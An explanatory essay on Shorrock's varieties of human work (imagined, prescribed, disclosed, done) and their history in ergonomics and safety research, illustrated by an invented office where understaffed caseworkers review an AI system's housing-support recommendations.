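# Work as imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

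## Planned work and actual work: where the distinction comes from

Ergonomics, also known as human factors, is the study of how people interact with the other elements of a system, according to the definition that *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?* takes from the discipline's international association. In this field, work-as-imagined is the idea that people have of a piece of work, work-as-prescribed is the written rules for it, work-as-disclosed is the accounts that people give of it, and work-as-done is the activity itself. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist in safety-critical industries, put the four terms together in 2016. The underlying distinction between planned and actual work is much older.

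### An invented office

In an invented example, an office receives applications for housing support, and an AI system recommends whether to grant or refuse each one. Five caseworkers review the recommendations, 1,000 a day in total, before any letter goes out. Their manager imagines caseworkers opening each file, comparing it carefully with the recommendation and overruling the system when it is wrong. The written procedure requires eight minutes of checks on each case. Every Friday the team leader reports that staff reviewed 100% of the recommendations.

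Five caseworkers who each work seven hours a day have 35 hours between them. With 1,000 cases a day, that leaves 126 seconds per case, provided nobody takes a break, answers the telephone or asks a colleague about a difficult file. At the prescribed eight minutes per case, the day's load would take about 133 hours. The five caseworkers could finish some 260 cases at that pace, roughly a quarter of the load.

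Shorrock's terms apply to this office as follows:

- **Work-as-imagined** is anyone's idea of how people do, did, will do or should do a piece of work, their own work included, such as the manager's picture of careful review.
- **Work-as-prescribed** is work as laws, rules, procedures, checklists and standards set it down, here the eight minutes of checks.
- **Work-as-disclosed** is what people say or write about work, whether or not they do it themselves, such as the team leader's figure of 100%.
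- **Work-as-done** is the actual activity, in its place and time, including the part that happens in the head: whatever the caseworkers do with their 126 seconds.

The caseworkers spend an average of at most 126 seconds on each case, so they cannot be following the procedure on every one. But the average does not show how they divide their time. One might read every refusal closely and pass the approvals after a glance, while another spends the same two minutes on each file. Either way, the weekly figure for reviewed cases would be 100%. The team leader need not be lying, because that figure is accurate if "reviewed" means that a caseworker opened the case and pressed a button.

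The office is also an example of human oversight of an AI system, in which a person monitors the system or reviews its outputs and can correct, reject or stop them. Oversight requires both attention to the output and the power to act on it. A caseworker who may overrule any recommendation but has no time to open the file has that power but can give the output little attention. Whether the office has working oversight therefore depends on its work-as-done, but an outsider who asks about it will probably receive the procedure and the weekly report instead.

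### Scientific management: the plan as the standard

Around the start of the twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Taylor developed *scientific management*, a method of studying jobs to find the best way of doing them. According to *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* (Carayon, Hancock and colleagues, 2015), Taylor and later Ford sought to prescribe work in the greatest possible detail. They wanted this because managers who know in advance how each worker will carry out each operation can plan and control production. Managers also had to supervise workers closely, because predictions about output hold only as long as workers follow the prescription.

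This approach historically came with the assumption that when practice differed from the plan, the plan was right and the practice was wrong, according to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, adds that "wrong" meant a less effective way of doing the job, not necessarily an error or a failure. He finds the same assumption in modern quality management and in Lean, a family of methods for removing waste from production that has since spread to services and health care.

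A manager of this school who discovered the 126 seconds would probably treat them as a fault in the caseworkers' method and respond with training or closer supervision. Taylor's work studies relied on timing, though, and anyone who timed the work would soon have noticed that eight minutes per case was impossible. Hollnagel identifies a different problem, which is that people who take the plan as correct look for deviations from it and usually notice only those in one direction. They notice a caseworker who skips a check, but may never notice one who catches a mistaken refusal by adding a check that the procedure lacks.

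Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London also opposed detailed prescription. They developed *sociotechnical systems theory*, which treats the people and technology of a workplace as parts of one system that managers should design as a whole. Under this theory, Carayon and colleagues report, work should be less prescribed, workers should have more room to decide, and semi-autonomous groups should replace individually supervised jobs. The researchers reasoned that nobody can anticipate every situation, so an organisation needs workers who can adapt when something unplanned happens. French and Belgian researchers reached a similar conclusion by studying the work itself.

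### Task and activity in French-speaking ergonomics

The French tradition started with psychological testing. For Work / Against Work's *Theme* page on ergonomics, part of an online collection about the place of work in human life, reproduces passages from a history by the ergonomist François Daniellou, who traces the analysis of work in France to two teams active just before and after the Second World War. Their main subjects were psychotechnics (the use of psychological tests to match people to jobs) and adult training. One team belonged to a laboratory that J.M. Lahy had founded in the national railway company. A researcher there, Pacaud, studied how to rate and validate tests, which led her to analyse work in real situations and make observations in the field. Nobody can tell whether a test picks out good railway workers without knowing what the work demands of them.

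Later writers most often trace the distinction between planned and actual work to Ombredane and Faverge's *L'analyse du travail* (1955). Hollnagel and Shorrock both do so, and Shorrock gives the French terms as *le travail prescrit* (prescribed work) and *le travail réalisé* (work as carried out). *For a Psychosocial Approach to Decent Work* credits the same book with the distinction between *task* and *activity*, which French-speaking ergonomists regard as classical. Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc took up these two terms in 1983, and safety researchers still refer to their version.

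The task is what the work system requires of a person. According to Carayon and colleagues, it results from everything that designers and managers could decide beforehand: machines, tools, rules, goals, the division of work, schedules, pace, quality goals and orders. Activity is how people actually behave in the resulting situation, and how they use their physical, mental and social abilities to reach the goals. *For a Psychosocial Approach to Decent Work* describes activity as a response that the worker constructs to the task, taking into account internal conditions such as age and health, and external ones such as tools, colleagues, management and noise. This response always differs from the expected task, and the difference indicates what the worker has added to cope with the conflict between the demand and the conditions.

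In the invented office, the task includes the queue of 1,000 cases, the software and the weekly target as well as the eight-minute procedure, and these contradict one another. The caseworkers' activity is how they deal with the contradiction, for instance by sorting the files into those that need reading and those that probably do not. Judged against the procedure alone, they fall about six minutes short per case, but someone studying their activity would also want to know how they choose which files to read, since the quality of the review now depends on that choice.

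Carayon and colleagues, drawing on Leplat, hold that prescribed and actual work always differ, and that actual work is especially hard to reduce to the prescribed task when it is mental or consists of handling information. Reviewing an AI system's recommendations is work of this kind. "Always" is a strong claim, and it rests on Leplat's analyses of work and an argument about uncertainty, not on a count of workplaces. Hollnagel is slightly more guarded. He allows that chip production and pharmaceuticals can, at considerable cost, come close to the controlled conditions that a complete plan requires, but he too considers exact prescription impossible in principle.

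For decades, outsiders found this body of work hard to follow. In *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, Daniellou (2005) admits that its concepts often met with "a form of irritated curiosity" at international meetings, which he attributes to the inadequacy of what French-speaking ergonomists had published in English. He sets out to explain how the concept of activity arose, as French teachers present it, and what followed from it for theory and method. He finds that it combines the influence of Soviet psychology with ideas already current in France, and warns that it is not quite the same as Yrjö Engeström's activity theory. By the time the article appeared, half a century after Ombredane and Faverge, English-speaking safety researchers were adopting a similar distinction under different names.

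### Resilience engineering: imagined and done

*Resilience engineering* is a branch of safety research that asks how people prevent accidents as well as why accidents happen. According to Hollnagel, the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done were important in the field's first discussions, which Sidney Dekker recorded in a 2006 book chapter. Hollnagel defines work-as-imagined as the explicit or implicit assumptions people have about how they or others should work. Work-as-done is how people actually do something, in a specific case or routinely.

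The change of vocabulary widened the idea from written prescriptions to include assumptions that nobody may ever have written down. Hollnagel points out that people have to imagine work in many situations, including when they design tools, schedule staff, or investigate an accident and ask how others should have acted. His diagram of these situations also includes auditing.

Researchers in this field often distinguish between people at the *sharp end*, who do the work directly, and people at the *blunt end*, who shape it from a distance, such as managers, designers and regulators. In the office, the caseworkers are at the sharp end. The manager, the author of the procedure and the company that built the AI system are at the blunt end. Hollnagel notes that these positions are relative. The team leader is at the blunt end from the caseworkers' position, but fairly close to the sharp end from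 a ministry's.

Hollnagel explains the difference between the two ends by feedback. A caseworker who plans to finish 200 files by evening can see at noon that she has finished 70, and can then change either the plan or her way of working. She notices the mismatch quickly because her planning and her work happen in the same place and at about the same time. The author of the procedure wrote it somewhere else, months earlier, from incomplete and partly outdated information, and may never learn how a working day turns out. Hollnagel writes that people at the blunt end undoubtedly do their best, but that it is practically impossible to predict how others will work at another time and place.

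He also does not reverse Taylor's verdict by declaring practice right. He thinks organisations should find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force work-as-done to comply with the plan. He also advises against rewriting the plan to match current practice, because practice changes with conditions, demands and resources. The gap between plan and practice then becomes a source of information. In the office's case, the 126 seconds are first a finding about staffing and volume, and only afterwards, if at all, about the caseworkers.

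### From two terms to four, and then to ten

Shorrock was still using the pair in the autumn of 2016. On 7 November, the technology publisher O'Reilly posted part of a conference talk by Shorrock, *Work as imagined and work as done* (2016). About a month later, Shorrock introduced the four terms in a blog post, "The Varieties of Human Work". *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (Hodges' Model, 2019), a post on a blog about reflection in health care, quotes its central passage and dates it 05/12/16. Shorrock's own blog puts the day before the month, so the date is 5 December 2016.

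In that passage Shorrock calls the distinction between imagined and actual work very old. Besides the French book of 1955, he cites an earlier example, "arguably", from the 1940s, when researchers analysed aircraft accidents in terms of cockpit design. He writes that the early ergonomists realised they had to consider both the work described in procedures and the work they observed. He then adds that there are more than these two varieties of work, and sets out four that usually overlap, though not completely.

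His four terms cover both of the older pairs. "Prescribed" corresponds to the French *prescrit*, and "imagined" to the first half of the resilience engineers' pair, while both traditions already had a term for the work itself. Only "disclosed" is new. If "imagined" and "done" were the only terms available for the invented office, the manager's picture and the written procedure would fall under one heading, although the manager may never have read the procedure. The team leader's report would have no clear place. Hollnagel's definition of work-as-done includes, in brackets, "descriptions of" how people do something. Read literally, this would make a report of 100% review count as work-as-done, although the report is only a statement about the work.

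*The archetypes of human work* (Shorrock, 2017), published on 13 January 2017, began a series on recurring patterns of agreement and disagreement between the varieties of human work. By the time of Shorrock's talk in New Zealand, *Whose Work is it Anyway?* (2019), there were four varieties and seven archetypes, with names such as "The Messy Reality" and "Taboo". SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, lists Shorrock as editor-in-chief since 2017 of *HindSight*, the magazine in which Hollnagel's article had appeared. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, publishes the magazine.

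Shorrock returned to the scheme twice in October 2020. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (2020), dated 15 October, concerned the gap between what people say about work and what they do. *Proxies for work-as-done* (2020) began a further series on 28 October. A *proxy* is anything that people use in place of work-as-done to understand or judge it, such as a record, log, observation or procedure. Shorrock claims that practically every attempt to understand or change work relies on proxies, because the people making the attempt are not considering the activity itself.

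The 2016 figure showed four overlapping varieties of work, whereas the slides for Shorrock's talk *Whose work is it anyway?* (2021) show work-as-done with nine proxies. These include imagined, prescribed and disclosed work, along with new terms such as work-as-measured and work-as-observed. Shorrock's *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (2024), a presentation to an aviation safety group in Brussels, has the same ten terms and seven archetypes. He describes the proxies and archetypes as "a tool for thinking and a social object for conversation", a more modest claim than calling them a tested theory.

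## Work as imagined and work as prescribed

In the invented office, the manager imagines caseworkers comparing each file with the AI system's recommendation, and the written procedure requires eight minutes of checks on each case. Only the procedure is a document that the office has issued and can enforce, but people easily confuse it with what the manager imagines because the two are so alike.

### An idea and a text

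Work-as-imagined includes every idea people have of a piece of work, but some published definitions are narrower. Hollnagel's covers assumptions about how work *should* be done, which leaves out beliefs about how it is done. In *Work-as-Imagined Solutioneering* (winter 2022–23), Shorrock defines the term as how people think others work, which leaves out people's ideas about their own jobs.

An idea about work can be a description of what people do or a demand about what they should do. Suppose a manager says that caseworkers open every file, but they don't. If the manager meant this as a description, it is false and the manager should correct it. It can still stand as a demand, because the manager can reply that caseworkers ought to open every file. People often switch between the two meanings without noticing. Hollnagel complains that accident investigations regress to sentences such as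 "if only they had done X", which state a demand instead of explaining what happened.

Work-as-prescribed is text that others can read, issued by someone with the authority to do so, so that superiors, inspectors or courts can hold people to it. Laws that require human oversight of AI systems and one-page checklists are both prescriptions. A prescription sets requirements rather than describing what people do, so practice cannot prove it false. It can still be impossible to follow, out of date or harmful.

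Every prescription nevertheless rests on its author's assumptions about working conditions. An NHS patient safety manager, in *Reflection on the varieties of human work*, quotes Shorrock's remark that the assumed staffing, competence, equipment and time are often somewhat better than in practice. Spending eight minutes on each of 1,000 cases would require about 19 caseworkers, but this office has five. The procedure doesn't mention staffing, but its author must have imagined a much larger office or far fewer applications.

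### Three borderline cases

Some people write rules without expecting anyone to follow them. In HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting the times their authors opened them. He says organisations often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and may write them after an incident to show that they had a policy. The counts don't show what each author expected, but someone writing for these purposes has little reason to imagine anyone using the document at work.

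Such a document is still work-as-prescribed, because its authority does not depend on its author's expectations. In the same article, the surgeon Craig McIlhenny describes a laser safety policy. Typically, a laser protection supervisor from a distant site writes the policy when the hospital buys the laser, without knowing local practice, and nobody updates it afterwards. The local team works around the policy where it is impractical, but if an incident occurs, the whole team is held to the outdated rules.

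A procedure may be out of date even if its author once did the job. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023), in *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, observe that a manager's view may reflect how the manager used to do the work, and so miss how the role has changed. A former caseworker who reviewed applications before the AI system arrived would remember real files and applicants. That experience can make the caseworker's idea of the work more accurate, but the idea is still work-as-imagined, and it becomes work-as-prescribed once the office issues it as a procedure.

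People sometimes imagine work accurately. Robert Long, a critic of current safety theory, objects that safety specialists now rank work-as-done morally above work-as-imagined. He argues that highly experienced people bring all they know into conversations about what might happen, and that this kind of imagining works well. His objection is fair against anyone who uses "imagined" to mean "mistaken". Shorrock comes close to doing so in a 2016 text, calling our imagination of others' work "a gross simplification" and incorrect in various ways. Shorrock adds that the degree of error depends partly on how far the imaginer's work and context differ from those of the person imagined, so someone who recently did casework should imagine it more accurately than a minister.

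Other tasks have no written procedure. For example, the office's procedure might not cover files in which two documents contradict each other. The manager may expect caseworkers to telephone the applicant, and the caseworkers may expect one another to ask a senior colleague. Both expectations are work-as-imagined, however firmly people enforce them, because nobody has written them down. A spoken order is harder to classify because it has authority but leaves no text to consult. It is best treated as an imagined demand until someone writes it down, since people may later disagree about what it required.

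When no procedure suits the work, investigators may apply the nearest one they can find. The anaesthetist Alistair Hellewell gives the example of a patient with a burst aneurysm of the main abdominal artery, who needs surgery at once. He considers this work too changeable to prescribe, and says that the standard procedures are usually designed for non-emergency surgery, so staff shorten them. Hellewell has known investigators to admonish practitioners for this after a bad outcome, though the deviation often goes unnoticed when the outcome is good.

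### Imagining one's own work and other people's

Hollnagel calls people's assumptions about their own work *egocentric* and their assumptions about other people's work *allocentric*. Allocentric assumptions lack the quick feedback that corrects a caseworker's plan for her own day. People of any rank can make both kinds. Hollnagel's diagram shows several people who each claim to know what they are doing and wonder whether the others do. Caseworkers also make assumptions about their manager's job, which may be as wrong as the manager's assumptions about casework.

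When an operator leaves the caseload, her idea of the job changes from egocentric (about her own work) to allocentric (about other people's work), and she no longer has daily experience to correct it. She may remain as confident as before, since she gets no sign that the work has changed.

Visits can restore some of the feedback. Shorrock (2023), in *A desk is a dangerous place from which to watch the world*, recalls a project in which operational staff felt anxious and unprepared for major changes. Management did not acknowledge this, which he blames on a failure to engage with staff in person, with empathy, in the reality of their work. But physical distance cannot be the whole explanation. An anonymous contribution to HindSight describes radiology request forms that the person asking for the procedure must sign. In the operating theatre the surgeon is usually scrubbed and sterile, so the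 anaesthetist often signs instead. Radiology managers had information that their radiographers were allowing this, but refused to believe it.

Feedback can also fail in one's own work. Ken Spearpoint, an emeritus consultant nurse, writes in the same collection that medical staff, usually anaesthetists, almost always push too much air or oxygen into a patient's lungs during resuscitation. When asked, anaesthetists know that this harms patients, but they do not notice that they are doing it and do not ordinarily realise it afterwards. Hollnagel says that mismatches in one's own work are usually easy to reconcile. This case suggests that the worker must be able to perceive the result that matters. A caseworker who counts her finished files at noon cannot tell how many of them are mistaken refusals, because she believed they were correct when she passed them.

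### The argument against complete prescription

Hollnagel holds that it is impossible, in practice and in principle, to prescribe precisely how work should be done. His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who prescribes work precisely must first assume the conditions in which people will do it. Hollnagel calls this assumed setting the "World-as-Imagined".
2. The prescription fits only if those conditions are known and someone can keep them within narrow limits.
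3. Highly regular production, such as chip-making, can come close to this if the return justifies the cost.
4. In most other industries, aviation and air traffic management included, such control is unattainable and perhaps undesirable.

In most workplaces, people will meet conditions the procedure's author did not foresee and will have to adjust. Hollnagel concludes that safety management must correspond to work-as-done and not rely on work-as-imagined.

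The argument depends mostly on its second and fourth steps, and the office illustrates both. Its procedure assumes enough staff for eight minutes per case, and the procedure's author cannot control how many people apply for housing support. The premises support the claim about practice better than the claim about principle. If control is unattainable because it costs too much or because demand fluctuates, an organisation with more money or steadier demand might attain it. Showing impossibility in principle would require a further premise, such as that no finite text can list every circumstance a worker may meet. Shorrock's own version is more cautious. He writes that it is *usually* impossible to prescribe all aspects of human work, even when people understand the work well, except for extremely simple tasks.

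The argument also applies only to precise prescription. A rule that a caseworker must read the file before a refusal letter is sent sets one condition and leaves open the order, method and pace of the work. Such a rule may still require more resources than are available, but it assumes far less about how the day will go than a sequence of timed steps does. Someone who accepts all four premises can therefore support many rules of this kind.

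### Leveson's objections and the case for rules

The sharpest criticism of Hollnagel's school comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 40 years in safety engineering. She criticises *Safety-II*, Hollnagel's proposal that organisations should study how things go right and try to make more things go right. He contrasts it with *Safety-I*, which studies what goes wrong and tries to prevent it. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and Safety-I a straw man. She bases her account of both on two of Hollnagel's books, from 2014 and 2018. Her criticism therefore covers more than procedures, but several parts of it apply to them.

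Leveson denies that engineers believe what Hollnagel attributes to them. According to his 2014 book, the usual practice of accident analysis and risk assessment implies that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson has never met an engineer who believed this, and points out that if risk assessors had assumed it, the risk would be zero and nobody would need an assessment. She also asks who is supposed to believe that all accidents are preventable. In his 2017 article, Hollnagel had quoted a description by Zwetsloot and colleagues of the "Zero Accident Vision", which rests on a belief that all accidents are preventable, if not immediately then in the longer run. Some people therefore do hold this belief, but the vision belongs to workplace safety, which Leveson complains that Hollnagel confuses with the almost entirely different field of engineering safe products and systems.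 Her objection is weaker for workplace safety than for engineering.

*Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post written during a workshop at which Leveson spoke, describes another disagreement between the two, about how far a system should depend on people adapting. In Leveson's view, if safety depends on human adaptation, the design engineers have not controlled the hazards properly. Resilience engineers consider that dependence inevitable because complex systems are messy. They add that adaptations usually contribute to safety, but investigators often notice only those that preceded an incident.

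Leveson's later work is closer to Hollnagel's position. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) accepts that people usually vary their performance for very good reasons, and says designers should ensure that this variation is not hazardous and that safety holds even when someone goes outside the safe boundaries. Hollnagel likewise wants to keep the variability of work within acceptable limits. They still disagree about who sets and secures those limits. A designer who plans controls in advance, away from the workplace, has to imagine other people's work, so Hollnagel's point about missing feedback applies to the designer too. In Leveson's favour, a designer who aims only to prevent hazardous states has less to foresee than someone who prescribes every step.

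Leveson also warns against learning from success. When losses do not occur, people tend to think that the risk has fallen, although it may not have changed. Her example is staff giving patients the wrong medication, which often does no harm. Studying the harmless cases will not solve the problem, but asking why the wrong medication reaches patients may. The same reasoning applies to the caseworkers' habit of passing approvals after a glance. A year without complaints would be little evidence that the habit is safe, because an applicant who wrongly receives support is unlikely to object.

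Prescriptions are especially useful where a worker cannot see the hazard or would learn of it too late. Leveson mentions infection control procedures, which hospitals introduce without waiting for a crisis. The resuscitation case also supports the rule-makers. The guidelines correctly specify how much air to give, and practitioners agree when asked, but they give a different amount in practice. Giving them the guideline again would probably change little, since they already know what it requires. They need something that shows them how much air they are giving as they give it.

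In *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, Simon Tulloch of the Danish Society for Patient Safety replies that Leveson draws on models and methods developed during the Second World War. This challenges her label more than her argument, because she says herself that the approach is not new. Hollnagel's own books contain the more useful reply. As Leveson notes with some frustration, he ends the first one by recommending that organisations keep their established practices and add the study of what goes right. If so, he does not ask anyone to discard infection control. In a separate critique in *Safety Science* (2022), Dominic Cooper complains that advocates of Safety-II have too little empirical evidence of better safety. That counts against Safety-II as a programme, but someone can distinguish a procedure from the manager's idea of the work without adopting it.

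### Two models of safety rules

Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research on workplace safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) and found two models of rules. In the first, experts at the top design rules as fixed, comprehensive limits on what operators may do, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. In the second, operators are experts in their own work who construct local, changing rules, and competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to varied situations.

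The first model suits the hazards just described. An individual doctor cannot discover at the bedside which practices spread infection, so somebody has to collect the evidence elsewhere and turn it into a rule. The model fails when managers treat every departure from the rule as misconduct, as with the surgical team that shortened a procedure written for planned operations. The second model explains that team's conduct well. Its weakness is that local experts can share a mistake and may have no way of discovering it. On its own, it would do little to help the anaesthetists who cannot tell how much air they are giving.

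Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that draws on both models and centres on monitoring and adapting the rules. On this view, issuing a procedure is an early step, and the organisation then has to learn how it works in practice.

### The fallacies of work-as-imagined

Shorrock has catalogued the mistakes that get in the way of such learning. In August 2019, at a conference in Durban, Shorrock (2019), in *The Fallacies of Work-as-Imagined (Aviation Version)*, listed seven fallacies: two about outcomes, three about work and two about intervention. The slides give most of them only as names. Spelled out and applied to the office, they come to roughly this:

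| Fallacy | Mistaken belief | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | An unusual outcome must have unusual causes | After a disastrous refusal, investigators look for what was special about that day, although the caseworker had spent two minutes on the file as usual |
| The first story | The error of the person closest to the event explains it | "The caseworker failed to check" |
| Mind projection | One's own picture of the work is the work | The manager is sure that caseworkers read every file |
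| The system-as-designed | The system runs as its designers intended | The manual promises warnings on doubtful cases, so the manager assumes that they appear |
| Technical rationality | Skilled work consists of applying known techniques to well-defined problems | The manager expects training in the procedure to settle files with contradictory documents |
| The magic bullet | One measure will solve a problem with many causes | The office adds a compulsory box, "I have read the file" |
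| Command-and-controlism | Tighter orders will bring practice into line | The required eight minutes become ten |

Shorrock calls mind projection the ultimate fallacy of work-as-imagined. The physicist E. T. Jaynes coined the term for mistaking one's own view of the world for a property of the world. The last fallacy is the most directly relevant to procedures. In *Procedures and Human Work*, a talk at a EUROCONTROL safety forum, Shorrock warned that tightening procedural requirements can remove freedom that people need to do the job. At ten minutes per case, the office would need about 24 caseworkers, so its five would be further from compliance.

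The list is a teaching aid, and Shorrock varies it. *Mind the Gap* (Shorrock, 2021) gives only four of the seven: mind projection, the system-as-designed, technical rationality and the magic bullet. None of them is unique to managers. For example, a safety specialist who assumes front-line staff always adapt wisely is also engaging in mind projection.

Shorrock describes a sequence of ten traps through which such mistakes become official. People reduce a complex problem to something simple, such as non-compliance, and someone has a solution ready, perhaps a checklist or a target. A project forms around the solution. Authorities may then require and monitor it, after which, Shorrock writes, there is no going back. The solution fails to resolve the problem and creates new ones. Staff adapt to keep the work going, and their adaptations make the solution appear to work. In an example printed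 with the article, a hospital's computer system could order tests but could not collate and distribute the results, so secretaries kept printing the results and handing them to consultants.

### Testing a draft procedure against practice

Shorrock's alternative is a cycle of seven steps:

1. Understand work-as-done.
2. Collaborate on work-as-imagined.
3. Design a prototype of work-as-prescribed together.
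4. Implement it in work-as-done.
5. Test work-as-imagined and work-as-prescribed against work-as-done.
6. Repeat until the gap between the three is acceptable.
7. Monitor the gap.

The 2021 version adds that one should understand the work "in context" and implement the prototype "incrementally". Incremental implementation is important because a prototype that a whole organisation must adopt at once is hard to withdraw.

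In the office, someone would first sit with the caseworkers to find out how they divide their 126 seconds. Suppose that 200 of the day's 1,000 recommendations are refusals. The manager and the caseworkers might agree that a wrongful refusal does the most harm, and draft a procedure that requires eight minutes on each refusal and a brief look at each approval. On paper, this barely fits into the 2,100 minutes available, since the refusals would take 1,600 minutes and leave under 40 seconds for each approval.

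One caseworker then tries it for a week, and her refusals average eleven minutes because many files contain contradictory documents. At that rate, the refusals alone would take 2,200 minutes, more than the whole day. The trial has corrected both the text and the shared picture of an ordinary refusal before the other four caseworkers had to work around the new rule. *Procedure is Work-as-Prescribed* (2021), a post on a quality management blog, recommends a similar step-by-step challenge under real conditions whenever an organisation reviews a procedure.

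Shorrock presents the cycle as advice, and these talks report no trial of it. Its sixth step also leaves open what makes a gap acceptable, and to whom. A manager under pressure might accept any gap that keeps the letters going out. Leveson's approach is stricter, because it accepts a gap only if it could not let a hazard through, in this case a refusal that nobody has examined. By that test, a caseworker could read the documents in a different order from the procedure but could not skip them.

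The seventh step continues for as long as the procedure is in force. If applications double or the supplier changes the AI system, the conditions it was drafted for no longer hold, even if its wording hasn't changed. Monitoring also has to cover the work itself. In McIlhenny's account, the laser protection supervisor visits the site but is assured that everyone follows the rules to the letter, and the policy stays the same.

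## Work as done, and the ways of knowing it

The laser protection supervisor went to the right building but got only a statement about the work. The supervisor would have learned more by staying to watch, but not everything, because part of any job is invisible and no job can be watched once it is over.

### Work that is over

Shorrock defines work-as-done as the work that people actually do, whether cognitive, verbal or manual. In the invented office, that includes weighing two documents against each other, asking a colleague about a date and pressing the button. It does not include the result, such as a refusal letter, which looks the same whether the caseworker read the file closely or only glanced at it.

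Shorrock (2023) writes in *Who Are We to Judge?*, a HindSight editorial, "Once work-as-done is done, it's gone." A recording preserves only some of it. A camera above a caseworker's desk would show an open file and a hand on the mouse, but not whether she was reading or thinking about something else. Much work is mental, so nobody else can observe it even as it happens.

Asking her may not be enough, because people cannot describe everything they know how to do. *WAx* (Patriarca, Falegnami and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *tacit knowledge* for skills, beliefs and mental models that people cannot easily put into words. One of its examples is a blacksmith who hears the blows, feels the weight of the hammer and adjusts each stroke. He could probably say that he adjusts, but hardly by how much. A caseworker who senses that something is wrong with a file may likewise struggle to say what it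 is. Other people don't notice what they are doing, like the anaesthetists who push too much air into a patient's lungs, so they may sincerely give a false account.

### The nine proxies

Anyone who wants to know about finished work therefore needs a proxy for it. Shorrock's wider scheme has nine of these proxies. He explicitly defines simulated, instructed and judged work. For analysed work he gives only examples, namely investigation reports and "just culture" algorithms, which are decision charts for deciding whether someone's conduct deserves blame. The table's definition of analysed work is inferred from those examples.

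| Proxy | What it is | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Work-as-imagined | Anyone's idea of how people do or should do the work | Whatever the person has never met or has forgotten |
| Work-as-prescribed | The work as rules, procedures and standards set it down | Conditions that the author did not foresee, and how people adjust to them |
| Work-as-disclosed | What people say or write about the work | What they cannot put into words or prefer to leave out |
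| Work-as-instructed | The explanation and demonstration of how to do the work | Exceptions and shortcuts that the teacher omits |
| Work-as-simulated | Work that people imitate or recreate in order to learn, test, design, research or assess | Real consequences, and the interruptions of an ordinary day |
| Work-as-observed | The work as someone sees it, in person or on video | The worker's thoughts, and how the work goes when nobody is watching |
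| Work-as-measured | Aspects of the work turned into numbers or categories, as in a data log | Everything that nobody chose to count |
| Work-as-analysed | The work as a method of analysis breaks it down | Whatever does not fit the method's categories |
| Work-as-judged | An evaluation of the work, reached through other proxies | Circumstances that those proxies do not cover |

The losses vary in size as well as type. *Work-As-Instructed* (2022), a post on a quality management blog, takes three attributes of instruction from Shorrock: fidelity, completeness and granularity. A trainer in the office might teach the comparison of file and recommendation exactly as caseworkers do it, but leave out files with contradictory documents. The lesson would have high fidelity but be incomplete. Granularity is the level of detail, so "compare the last three payslips with the bank statement" is finer than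 "check the income".

A simulation can preserve many features of real work. To study job interviews, Thompson and colleagues asked two experienced recruiters to recruit for a fictional graduate post. The recruiters wrote their own questions, students applied on a form, and three fixed cameras filmed the interviews. In Shorrock's terms, the researchers observed simulated work on video, although they present the study as one of work-as-done. The conversations were real, but no job was at stake, and the students took part for feedback and experience. Recruiters might ask different questions if they had to work with the person they chose.

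The boundaries between the proxies are not always sharp. Shorrock counts data logs as measurement, whereas Patriarca and colleagues treat a machine's logs as its disclosure of its own work. Both views are reasonable, because a log of how long each file was open is a measurement, but a designer chose to record this and not, say, how far down the caseworker scrolled. *Work-as-measured* can also measure the wrong thing. *Types of Work, an Explainer*, from the same blog, notes that such measures can lack stability and validity. In the office's log, a file left open while the caseworker answers the telephone would look like one she read with care.

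### How people assemble a judgement

Suppose a caseworker refuses an application by mistake and the applicant loses her home. The office holds an inquiry. According to the log, the caseworker had the file open for 95 seconds. She tells the investigator that it looked like an ordinary refusal. The investigator, who did casework years ago, remembers that careful people always looked for a missing payslip, and concludes that she was careless.

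According to Shorrock, people piece such fragments together into a mental picture of the work and then judge the picture. Here the log is work-as-measured, the interview is work-as-disclosed and the investigator's memory is work-as-imagined. No one can now observe the 95 seconds of casework itself. The investigator also needs a standard, which usually comes from work-as-prescribed, in this case the required eight minutes, or from ideas about how people ought to work. Shorrock argues that the more partial, biased or out of context the fragments are, the less just the judgement will be.

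The standard may also change after the event. Hollnagel describes a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, and Shorrock observes that organisations tend to want efficiency until something goes wrong, and then ask why people were not thorough. The day before the inquiry, the office would have judged the caseworker by how many files she finished. Shorrock also points to *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. If the refusal had happened to be correct, the same 95 seconds would not have led to an inquiry.

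Most of the available fragments date from shortly before the outcome and come from the people nearest to it. Shorrock remarks that aircraft have flight deck recorders but there are no office recorders. The log contains the caseworker's 95 seconds, but the meeting where managers settled on five caseworkers may have left no trace. That decision affected every case, yet an investigator would find its influence harder to see and much harder to prove.

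Shorrock accepts that regulators, courts and supervisors have to judge work, but asks people to remember that judging is also a human performance, subject to time pressure and professional habits. A prosecutor, a competency examiner and a safety specialist will attend to different things in the same event. The editorial is an argument, not a study of inquiries, and Shorrock says only that the biases he lists "seem to have a reasonable evidence base". His account of how people assemble a judgement is easier to check, because anyone can take an inquiry report and note which proxy each finding depends on.

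Such a check would often show that several proxies have one origin. An investigation report that relies on an interview repeats any mistake made in the interview, so agreement between the two is little extra evidence. Shorrock's 2024 slides link the proxies with labels such as "inform" and "is a basis for", which also implies caution about counting them as nine separate pieces of evidence.

### Hand hygiene with and without an auditor

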